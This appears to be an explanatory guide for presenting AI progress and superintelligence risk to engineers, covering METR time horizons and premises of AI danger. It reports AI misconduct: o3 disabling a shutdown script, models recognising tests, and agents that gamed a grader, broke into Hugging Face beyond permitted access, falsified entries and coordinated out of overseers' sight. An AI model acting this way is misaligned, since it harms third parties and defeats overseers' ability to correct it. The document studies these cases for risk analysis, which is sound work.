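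People predicted growth better from the logarithmic chart but read values less accurately from it. When asked whether the Czech outbreak would grow like the large one in Spain or the small one in Finland, 96% answered correctly from the logarithmic chart and 60% from the linear one. But when asked to read a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 on the logarithmic axis, only 42% chose the right value, about 300, while 86% read the same figure correctly from the linear chart. Many of those who misread the logarithmic axis chose 500, as if it were linear.

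The computer scientists did not do significantly better than the linguists on any of the five questions, though they were more confident. On the logarithmic chart, 62% of them wrongly chose 500, twice the share among the linguists. But with only about 24 students for each combination of subject and chart, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage. When the students had to predict a figure from the linear chart and the correct answer was 640, the computer scientists answered 414 on average and the linguists 282.

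Everyone then read a two-slide lesson and answered again, and the students with more mathematics improved much more. The computer scientists' average prediction rose to 615, while the linguists' reached only 406. For the point halfway up the logarithmic axis, the share of correct answers rose from 35% to 89% among the computer scientists and from 50% to 58% among the linguists. The second set of charts also had more labels and gridlines, and nobody saw those charts without the lesson, so the lesson may not explain all of the improvement.

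Working scientists also misread logarithmic axes. *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation* (Menge, MacPherson and colleagues, 2018) found at least one such axis in 22% of the papers that the journal *Ecology* published in 2015. It also surveyed nearly 1,000 ecologists, some of whom saw two populations plotted on logarithmic axes. Most of that group wrongly thought that one population always changed less steeply than the other. The ecologists' confidence with logarithms was unrelated to how well they understood them. According to *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!*, Menge's blog post about the survey, a journal rejected an early version of the paper partly because a referee had misread its axes, taking a range of 1 to 100 metres to be 10 to 10^100 metres.

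Expertise in the subject helps somewhat. *How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth* (Christandl and Fetchenhauer, 2009) found in four experiments that experts also underestimated growth, but by less than laypeople. The errors were large. An economist's blog post, *Pessimistic Bias Strikes Again?*, quotes a result for growth of 5% a year over 25 years, where the correct total was 238.64%. About nine in ten participants answered too low. Incentives made no difference to accuracy.

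There is less evidence about mathematical training itself than some reviews imply. In *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022) state that even people with an advanced education in mathematics show the bias. They cite two studies, but one of these, by Christandl and Fetchenhauer, recorded only general education, according to *Is my visualization better than yours?* Wagenaar and Sagaria found no benefit from mathematical sophistication. But in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that those who knew more mathematics underestimated exponential growth less.

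Technical training therefore probably weakens the bias without removing it, and it helps people learn quickly from a short correction. None of these experiments tested AI engineers. Engineers can project a trend exactly in a few seconds with a calculator, so the bias matters when nobody does the calculation, such as when a team glances at a slide and decides that the logs can wait until next quarter.

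### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes what is probably the best-known graph of AI progress. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains how METR makes it. METR pays programmers to do tasks that take from a few seconds to about 30 hours, records how long each one takes, and gives the same tasks to AI models. One task, which takes a person about eight hours, is to speed up a program for testing trades without breaking any of its functions.

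For each model, METR then fits a curve that relates success to the length of the task. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, write it in a form equivalent to

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the time a person needs, p is the model's chance of success, and s sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. So h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. It is not the time the model itself spends working, which may be much shorter.

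GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. By Lee's figures, GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025, which is 5,400 times as long, or a little over twelve doublings. The doubling time depends on which models the calculation includes. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR reported a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

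We can try these rates on a real case. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, and METR's January table gave it a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. The projection is

horizon = 60 minutes × 2^(346 ÷ doubling time in days)

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Projected horizon after 346 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 3.4 hours |
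| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 6.2 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 15 hours |

The error from exponential growth bias could easily exceed the difference between these rows. Someone with a β of 0.39 who heard the fastest rate would guess about 2.9 hours, which is less than the correct projection from the slowest rate.

METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, between the two faster projections. Presenting this as a successful forecast would be misleading. METR calculated the doubling times in January 2026, mostly from models already released, so the rates already reflect much of the growth they appear to predict. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so the starting and ending estimates may not be exactly comparable.

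The estimate is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon started at one hour, the doubling time would be 149 days at the 5-hour end and 57 days at the 66-hour end. The result is evidence that progress over that year was faster than the long-run rate, but it is too imprecise to show whether the doubling time was closer to 131 or 89 days.

Schonger and Sele's results suggest asking about dates as well. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach 160 hours, about a working month, in January 2027 at the fastest rate, June 2027 at the middle rate and February 2028 at the slowest. Engineers whose estimates of a year's growth differ by a factor of five may be surprised that their dates differ by only thirteen months.

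### Doubting that the trend continues

An engineer can get all these sums right and still expect the doubling to stop. The speaker can check by asking how long the horizon will be in February 2027 if it keeps doubling every 131 days, and how likely it is to keep doubling. Someone who answers "about 83 hours" and "10%" understands exponential growth but doubts that the doubling will continue. The speaker should then ask why, because there are some good reasons for doubt.

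An S-shaped curve, also called a logistic curve, looks almost the same as an exponential at first, but it begins to slow at its midpoint and then levels off at a ceiling. Ge and colleagues fitted such a curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and found that the midpoint had already passed, on 6 June 2025. Their version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *Position*, has the firmer title "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", but its stated aim is only to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. In the earlier version, Ge and colleagues say that continued exponential growth is plausible too.

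The curve from Ge and colleagues fits the recent models well partly because of how they measured the error. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss by a factor of two counts the same for a model with a two-second horizon as for one with a two-hour horizon. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. Missing GPT-2's horizon by a factor of 100 is then an error of about three minutes, while missing a three-hour horizon by 20% is an error of 36 minutes. After squaring, the larger error counts more than a hundred times as much, so a handful of recent models largely determine the shape of the curve. Ge and colleagues admit that comparing the two fits by this measure is unfair, and that they had too little data to hold any back for a test.

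Results from later models make the simple S-curve look wrong. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. The best models in mid-2025 had horizons of roughly two hours, so a midpoint in June would put the ceiling near four hours. METR has since changed its set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon from a little over two hours to about three and a half. A similar adjustment would raise the ceiling to seven hours at most. Opus 4.6, released the same week as the paper, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, though the low end of its confidence interval is below seven. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

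The second model in the paper is harder to dismiss. It separates a model's basic ability from what it gains by training to reason through a problem step by step:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes, and each part follows its own S-curve. Ge and colleagues proved that the product of several S-curves with staggered midpoints keeps growing rapidly until the last curve starts to flatten. On this view, a long exponential trend lasts only as long as new technologies keep taking over from older ones that reach their limits.

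They put the midpoint for basic ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. Their projection stays close to METR's until early July 2026 and then falls below it, so only results from the past few months' models could distinguish the two, and METR's tasks are now too short to provide them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, offers some indirect evidence. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about the same pace as the previous year. Nobody can convert those points into hours, but the scores show no sign of a plateau so far.

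The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), makes a more general objection, which he calls the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby may double its weight in its first four months, but it will not keep doubling at that rate. If it did, an eight-pound baby would pass a trillion pounds at age twelve. Marcus suggests that AI could run short of energy or chips, or that its methods could work less well on problems where a computer can't check the answer.

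People who compare AI progress to a baby's growth are right that exponential growth ends, and it would be silly to extend METR's trend line for twenty years. But we know roughly when babies stop growing because we have seen billions of adults, and nobody has seen AI reach its limit. The comparison therefore gives no reason to expect the trend to slow next year rather than in 2032.

Marcus's objection to the 50% standard is more specific. Few companies would let an agent work alone if it failed half the time. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then

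p = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, this agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under four hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. If horizons double every 131 days, the agent's successors would take about seven months to reach 80% success on 12-hour tasks, and more than two years to reach 99%. Real models need not follow this pattern, but the 50% figure is a poor guide to when an agent will be dependable.

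A delay does not mean that growth has levelled off, though. Marcus himself notes that METR's 80% graph has the same general shape, and in May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated its doubling time at 4.2 months. Low reliability is also less reassuring for harmful tasks, because an agent trying to break into a system may need to succeed only once, while a customer needs an agent to succeed every time. If each attempt has a 50% chance, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 97% of the time. Attempts by copies of the same model are rarely independent, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 50%.

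The same simple model suggests why horizons might grow exponentially. Halving the rate of fatal mistakes doubles the horizon, so if researchers keep halving the error rate at regular intervals, the horizon will keep doubling too. Ge and colleagues mention work by Sinha and others showing that even shrinking gains in accuracy per step can add up to exponential growth in task length. Engineers who train models may have informed opinions about whether error rates can keep falling like this, and they are likely to find that a better question than whether they "believe in" the graph.

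Engineers can also reasonably question what METR measures. Its tasks come from software work and are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. In an office, people have to work out what the task is, talk to colleagues and deal with changing goals. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, METR has scored its tasks at about 3 on a 16-point messiness scale, compared with 7 or 8 for ordinary software engineering. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do half of what an engineer does in a day and a half.

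The estimates for the best models also depend on very few tasks. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the Opus 4.6 estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. He was probably recalling the figure from before the March correction. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Few good programmers can also take a month off.

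This noise affects the latest point more than the long trend. The interval from 5 to 66 hours spans a factor of 13, which is under four doublings, or about 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. That is far too wide to show whether AI progress sped up in early 2026, but an error of under four doublings can't account for the twelve doublings since 2019.

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, gave the best-known defence of extrapolation in his September 2025 essay "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again". He compared people who thought AI had stalled to the politicians and journalists who treated Covid-19 as a remote possibility long after the trend was obvious. To answer the complaint that METR tests only software, he cited GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks that OpenAI collected from professionals in 44 occupations, on which the best models were already close to human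 experts. Like METR's tasks, however, these come with complete instructions, so GDPval covers more subjects but not much messier work.

The Covid-19 comparison can support either side, because people who dismissed the early doublings were badly wrong, but every wave of infections also peaked. Schrittwieser's predictions are better evidence than his analogy, because we can check them. PPC Land reports that he expected models to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. On METR's measure, that happened by February, or by May if we discount Opus 4.6 because of the wide interval around its result. He also expected at least one model to match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026, which is harder to judge.

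For the next year or so, an engineer should take continued doubling seriously, because it has held for seven years and the most specific forecast of an early plateau has fared badly. Beyond that, the forecast depends on whether the relay continues and whether AI begins to speed up AI research (see "Setting out the superintelligence argument and the objections to it"), and nobody has good data on either.

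### Drawing an honest chart

A speaker should show the same data on a linear and a logarithmic axis, side by side. The logarithmic chart shows whether the doubling time is changing, because steady doubling makes a straight line and a slowdown bends it downward. The linear chart shows how large the latest gains are in hours. If a model gained one hour a year, its line on the logarithmic chart would keep getting flatter. People get this wrong even when they are arguing about METR's graph. One reader commented under Marcus's article that "linear progress on a log scale looks exponential".

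The labels on the logarithmic axis should be durations that engineers recognise, such as one minute, one hour and one working day. Calling Bullshit, a website about misleading uses of data, warns that labelling the axis with the logarithms themselves can lead readers to misread the scale. A few labelled gridlines between the main ones would help readers who would otherwise take the halfway point to be 500.

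The caption should give doubling times instead of growth rates. For METR's trend, it should give all three doubling times with their starting years, because someone in the audience will know that a speaker who shows only "89 days" has picked the most alarming one. For other trends, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, recommends the rule of 72, under which something growing by x% a week doubles in roughly 72 ÷ x weeks.

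Showing intermediate steps also helps. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures* describes an experiment by Lammers and colleagues in which Americans estimated the spread of Covid-19 more accurately after working through it step by step. For the horizon, the steps would be 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, with a date beside each. Kucharski also suggests having people write down a prediction before they see the outcome, because people easily forget how wrong they were. A speaker can hide the last two points on the graph, ask the engineers to mark where they expect them, then reveal them.

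The chart should show a confidence interval for every point and include the 80% horizons alongside the 50% ones. The caption should state that the tasks are software tasks. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the chart should shade that region. The trend line should be dashed beyond the last measurement, with Ge and colleagues' two-part curve next to it so the audience can see where the forecasts diverge.

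The speaker should write on the slide what result would show that the trend had ended. A single disappointing model is not enough. If progress had stopped completely with Opus 4.6, the projected line, doubling every 131 days, would have taken almost eleven months to rise above 66 hours, the top of that model's interval, so for most of a year nobody could have been sure that progress had stopped. A fair test might be to conclude that the doubling has slowed if, in February 2027, the best model's whole interval lies below the projected 83 hours. Somebody would first have to build and time a set of tasks that take people a hundred hours or more, because METR's longest take about 30.

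## Setting out the superintelligence argument and the objections to it

METR's graph shows how long a task AI systems can finish, but the ability to finish long tasks doesn't by itself make a system dangerous. The argument for danger has several steps, and engineers can judge it best if the speaker states each step separately, so that they can dispute one without having to reject the rest.

1. AI systems may come to exceed human ability at nearly all intellectual work.
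2. Training does not guarantee that a system will pursue the goals its designers intend.
3. Many different goals would give a capable system reason to resist correction.
4. Testing may not reveal the problem in time.
5. AI that improves AI may shorten the time people have to respond.

These premises lead to the conclusion that humanity loses control for good only if people also cannot contain the failure or recover from it, a step that speakers often leave out. The fifth premise is optional because slow progress could end just as badly, though fast progress leaves less time to find and repair mistakes.

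A "goal" here is only an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably pushes toward, even when the obstacles change, as a chess program's behaviour pushes toward checkmate. The argument doesn't rely on consciousness, and a speaker should say so early. In *AI Safety*, a sceptic's notes on a conversation with the safety researchers Jeffrey Ladish and Eli Tyre, the writer thought it relied on a kind of consciousness unlike ours and found that almost impossible to imagine.

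### Greater ability and unintended goals

I. J. Good wrote about superintelligence in the mid-1960s, calling it an "ultraintelligent machine". For an engineer, the first premise means that human skill is not the upper limit. A data centre doesn't have to fit in a skull or run on about 20 watts, as a brain does.

Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Anthropic measured these figures itself, however, and GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete in hours or days. More basically, *AI Safety* argues that thinking a hundred times faster would make a person more capable, but that it isn't clear how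 much more.

Stuart Russell centred his 2019 book *Human Compatible* on the second premise, comparing AI designers to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Wiener had worried about the same thing. In engineering terms, the score that training improves is the real specification, as it was for the program that steered its boat in circles.

A program can learn the wrong goal even when its training rewards the right one. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a program trained on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program ran past it to the end of the level, because training had never separated getting the coin from going right.

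Bostrom added a philosophical claim, the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. It implies that we can't assume a more intelligent system will be kinder. But the thesis is about what is possible, and is little help in predicting which goals training is likely to produce.

The best evidence against the second premise is how well today's language models understand ordinary requests. A model asked for paper clips won't propose mining the planet, because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing what people usually mean. This refutes the crude version of the premise, in which a machine takes every word literally, but not the version in which a system can know what people mean and still do something else.

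### Why a system might resist correction

The third premise, in its general form, is called instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described it in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*. Bostrom listed five things that would help with nearly any final goal: continuing to exist, keeping the same goal, becoming more intelligent, and having better technology and more resources. Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even though it has no fear of death.

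We can write the reasoning as a small calculation. Suppose a system will complete its task with probability s if it keeps running, and people will switch it off first with probability q. If it accepts this, its chance of success is (1 − q)s. If it can prevent the shutdown, but doing so lowers its chance of success by c, the chance becomes s − c. Resisting is therefore better for the task whenever

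qs > c

With s = 0.9 and q = 0.2, resisting makes success more likely overall as long as the act of resisting lowers the chance of success by less than 18 percentage points. The inequality doesn't depend on what the task is, so the argument applies to many goals.

It also shows where the argument can fail. If people would easily catch a system that resisted, c is large and resisting leaves the system worse off. This is a good reason to be calm about weak systems, but c probably falls as systems become more capable. If the task lasts two minutes, nobody is likely to interrupt it, so q is close to zero. A system also may not choose its actions by comparing outcomes in this way. A language model that has learned to imitate helpful people might accept a shutdown because helpful people would.

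Designers can also try to change the calculation. In 2016 Russell, with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, analysed a robot that is unsure what its owner wants. Suppose its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the owner and a 40% chance of −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot leaves the owner free to stop it, and the owner stops only bad plans, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot does best by keeping the off-switch working. But this works only if the owner can recognise a bad plan and the robot remains unsure, and nobody knows how to train a frontier model to reason like this reliably.

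The experiments on shutdown are suggestive at most. In 2025 Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of problems and warned it that the computer would shut down partway through. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, and did so in 7 of the 100 runs where the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then ran a similar test with instructions that clearly gave the shutdown priority over the problems, and the resistance disappeared. The model had apparently been resolving a conflict between two orders. That is less sinister than a drive to survive, but real instructions often conflict too.

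### Testing and the time to respond

Bostrom called the extreme form of the fourth premise the "treacherous turn". A system that can tell it is being tested behaves well until it is strong enough not to need to. Engineers know a version of this from Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. People wrote that software deliberately, but the worry about AI is that training could produce the same result without anybody intending it.

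Models sometimes recognise tests. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that special training had cut covert rule-breaking by o3 from 13% of trials to 0.4%. The retrained model also mentioned more often that it might be being tested, so part of the improvement may have come from the model recognising the tests.

In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned what he called the "brain in a box" picture behind the treacherous turn. This picture assumes that one very capable system arrives suddenly in a world that has seen nothing like it. If progress is smooth, weaker and clumsier systems will misbehave first, and people will learn from them.

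Whether progress will be smooth depends partly on the fifth premise. Good argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. An engineer can treat this as a feedback loop and ask whether its gain is above or below one. Chan and colleagues do so with a simplified model that ignores shortages of computing power and data. If A is the quality of AI software and AI does all the research, then

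growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much additional research labour helps, and β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as the software improves. The ratio r = λ ÷ β is the return to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

With average values from past data (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The widely quoted figure of a year and a half comes from this calculation.

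The 17-month figure is sensitive to r, which is uncertain. The estimates of r cover three subfields of AI, and in two of them the 90% interval extends below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. The loop fades out if r is below 1. An r of 1.1 is inside all three intervals and, with β unchanged, would lengthen the 17 months to about five years.

Chan and colleagues also point out that the data come from years when companies were rapidly adding computing power, so some of the progress credited to researchers may be due to hardware. Other errors, such as ignoring improvements made after a model's initial training, push the estimate the other way. The calculation shows that a rapid acceleration is possible, but not that one is likely.

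### The Hugging Face break-in as a test case

The July 2026 incident is the best-documented case for testing these premises. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on security puzzles, many of which could not be solved by the permitted method. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 puzzles. Those 198 made up 93% of the puzzles that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

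Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board had joined the attack. They concluded that most were trying to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could make a forbidden answer look legitimate, whereas an early account by Fortune (2026) said the agents were looking for answers to the test. The agents were wrong about the grader, which would have accepted the answers they already had, so they gained nothing by breaking into another company.

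This supports the second premise most. The instructions named the permitted method and said that any other would fail. The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as out of bounds and joined it anyway. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had.

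The evidence for the third premise is mixed. Some agents abandoned their own puzzles to collect access and information that might be useful to the group, as instrumental convergence predicts. But others took risks that ended their own runs to help the group learn something, so self-preservation was not their overriding goal. When Hugging Face shut them out, the agents that Wijk and colleagues quote noted that they had lost access, and some just waited.

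Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, and these all appeared to be small trials. The reasoning that the investigators saw was about fooling the grader, not people. An engineer who keeps putting off moving her logs should still hear the 7% figure.

It is harder to judge from this case whether testing reveals such behaviour in time. A test did reveal it, but another company was harmed in the process. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier signs or failed to act on them. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant that was.

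OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it was not running them on this evaluation. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI has an interest in judging its own safeguards favourably, but if the estimate is right, the behaviour was detectable.

The incident gives little support to the first premise and almost none to the fifth. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software, which takes skill, but they also got in one another's way and misread the grader. No AI system involved built a better one. The incident also doesn't show that people can't contain such a failure, because Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and OpenAI began stopping the remaining runs on 19 July.

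Wijk and colleagues had far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running that model had joined the attack. They can't rule out that the model misled them. Their remit did not include studying how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to study such causes, for example by removing parts of the training data and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

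### The researchers' objections

The 97 researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 raised many of the objections that a speaker will hear today. Of these, 55 said at some point that the argument about unintended goals was valid, and 58 said at some point that it was not, so at least 16 said both.

Some thought normal development would solve the problem. Companies have good reason to fix a product that ignores its users, and newer models do follow instructions better than older ones. OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. Since July it has also been training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. But commercial pressure works on failures that customers notice, and developers can learn by trial and error only if people survive the errors. Normal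 development will probably fix frequent and visible failures, but the argument about superintelligence concerns a rare failure that might be hidden.

Others expected testing to catch any problem before release. Airlines don't fly untested aircraft, and a deceptive system would find it very hard to fool many different tests run by people looking for deception. But the break-in happened during a test, months before anybody would have released the main model, if they ever had. Testing a dangerous ability is safe only if the system stays contained. And although testing can catch many problems, it can't show what a system will do in circumstances that no test can imitate, such as having real power.

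The most popular reply to instrumental convergence was that designers would not write an objective that led to it. LeCun said in a 2019 online debate with Russell that someone would have to be incredibly stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without any safeguards. He may be right about machines with written objectives, but developers don't write down a language model's goals. They reward behaviour and hope that the right goal results. In July the agents worked around the written rule even though it was clear. Better grading can still help, particularly if it rewards a model for admitting that it can't do the task.

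The other common objection was that people will oversee the AI. This objection is stronger now than in 2022 because software can read a model's reasoning as it works and alert a person when something looks wrong. But the agents in July sent more than 70,000 messages and files, which is too many for people to read without help from AI, and they then need a reason to trust that AI. Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem. The objection mostly holds for present systems, provided that someone turns the monitors on and has the authority to stop a run.

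Several researchers said that alignment doesn't have to be perfect, since society already copes with buggy software and employees who have their own agendas. This is correct, and a speaker should concede it at once. The superintelligence argument depends on only one kind of imperfection, a severe failure that nobody can reverse. A system with mildly wrong goals is just a nuisance if it lets people correct it. Nobody can yet say how much error is tolerable in a system with a given amount of power.

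A related objection was that humans are misaligned too. We have lived with dictators and fraudsters for thousands of years, and institutions have usually limited the damage. But a dictator needs thousands of people to obey him, can't copy himself, and eventually dies. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. The objection is still useful because it suggests applying to AI the controls we already use on people, such as separating duties and auditing accounts. It also draws attention to the people who control AI. Seventeen of Gates's interviewees thought misuse was a bigger problem than misalignment.

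### Chollet, Narayanan and Kapoor, and LeCun

Some sceptics start from a different picture of the technology, so treating their position as an objection to a single premise would miss most of it.

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, and is not a quantity stored in a brain that a machine can simply increase. Most of what people can do, he said, comes from the civilisation around them. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, since discoveries produce better tools for making discoveries, yet its progress has been roughly linear even as the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

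His evidence about science is a claim that returns diminish, which is what r measures. Science is not an exact comparison for AI, because better AI software would create more AI researchers, while a discovery in physics doesn't create more physicists. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's existing computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of AI researchers once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs.

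Chollet's point about the environment has held up better. *AI Safety*, whose writer was strongly influenced by the essay, notes that an AI system could improve by talking to people, but only at the speed people talk. A PhD student told Field and colleagues that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, and that models tend to learn what is typical in their data. Adding a million researchers with average judgement might not help much.

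In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as gradually. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and people adopting those products. Adoption takes decades because organisations have to change how they work, and it is slowest where mistakes can kill people. On this view, a system gains power only when people give it power, and they will do so after it has performed well on less important tasks.

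Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can make a model safe in isolation, because harm depends on where people use it. They prefer defences outside the model, such as limited permissions, monitoring and the ability to shut systems down. The events of July 2026 partly support this view, since safeguards around the model would have made a large difference. But they also expose a weakness in it, because the agents had no customers and nobody had decided to trust them with anything. They took access they hadn't been given, inside a company that was still only testing them. Slow adoption therefore protects society less from systems that a few companies run internally than from those it adopts.

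LeCun argues that language models can't be reliable over long stretches and that human-level AI needs a system with an internal model of the physical world. A language model produces an answer one word or word fragment at a time. If each piece has the same chance of taking the answer irretrievably off course, longer answers are more likely to fail, just as longer tasks are for an agent that could make a fatal mistake in any minute. With a risk of one in a thousand per piece, an answer of a thousand pieces has a 37% chance of staying on course, and one of ten thousand has practically none.

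This calculation assumes that a model can't notice a mistake and correct it. Models trained to reason do that routinely, and some of the agents in July worked for days, producing records millions of tokens long, so the calculation is a poor guide to current systems. LeCun's broader view that something essential is missing is still an open question, and many of the researchers in Field's earlier survey shared it. But it is an objection to only one route to superintelligence. LeCun left Meta to build the alternative, and if he succeeds, the other premises will apply to his systems too, though he believes he can design them to stay within safe limits.

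### From thought experiments to failure analysis

Speakers usually explain these premises with a story, and engineers are good at finding fixes for the problem in it. If a speaker describes the paper-clip machine, they suggest a limit of a thousand clips. If the speaker says the machine would then spend forever checking its count, they suggest a time limit. The discussion soon turns to fixing the example, and the engineers reasonably conclude that the danger comes from a careless specification.

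The story can also fail with people who are willing to engage with it. *AI Safety* accepts most of what Ladish and Tyre said about the present world, but its writer felt unable to judge the philosophical steps and so gave weight to what the experts seemed to think. That response is honest, but the outcome is bad because a listener who defers to experts has learned nothing about the argument.

A more familiar setting helps somewhat. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) contains some of the conversations, and one reader suggested using their "CEO example" to introduce the risk to people who know AI. In it, an AI runs a company and needs human approval for its plans. It works out that leaving bad news out of its memo to the board will get them approved more often. Engineers who have written status reports can see how that might happen. But they can still answer that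 no board would appoint an AI, and some of Gates's interviewees wanted examples from existing systems.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a well-known method of system-level failure analysis that Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed for aircraft, spacecraft and similar machines. The team first names the losses it wants to prevent. It then draws who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. For every control action, the team asks what happens if somebody fails to take it, takes it when they shouldn't, takes it at the wrong time, or stops too soon. Finally, it looks for the reasons any of these could happen.

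The July incident fits this method well. The loss was damage to another company. The decision on 7 July to restart the evaluations after the outage was an unsafe control action, because the people handling the outage lacked information that another team had held since May. A second control action, stopping the runs, came late because the monitors weren't connected to this evaluation. An engineer can accept this analysis without having an opinion about whether machines have goals.

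The team can then repeat the exercise with a more capable agent in the diagram. Some controls, such as keeping a machine off the network, will work as before because they don't depend on the agent being stupid. Others depend on the agent missing a flaw, not noticing that it is under test, or writing down its reasoning honestly, and these weaken as capability grows. The team can list the controls that weaken, and the team with the logs would include its storage permissions. Making this list derives the fourth premise from the team's own system, and the speaker can then ask what would be left if every control on it failed.

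The method finds only failures in the system as drawn, and it doesn't estimate probabilities. A team could fix every failure on its list and wrongly conclude that it had dealt with the risk from superintelligence.

### Multiplying the premises

People who want a number can extend the questionnaire's two-step calculation to the whole chain by estimating the probability of each step and multiplying. The estimates below are invented. The fifth premise, fast progress, has no separate row because it would raise the figures in the last two rows.

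| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence exists by 2050 | 80% |
| Such a system has seriously unintended goals | 60% |
| It resists correction | 50% |
| Testing doesn't reveal this in time | 40% |
| People can't contain it or recover | 25% |

The product is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.024, or 2.4%. This may surprise engineers who think most of these steps are at least fairly likely and expect a larger number, as well as those who had dismissed the subject and expect a smaller one.

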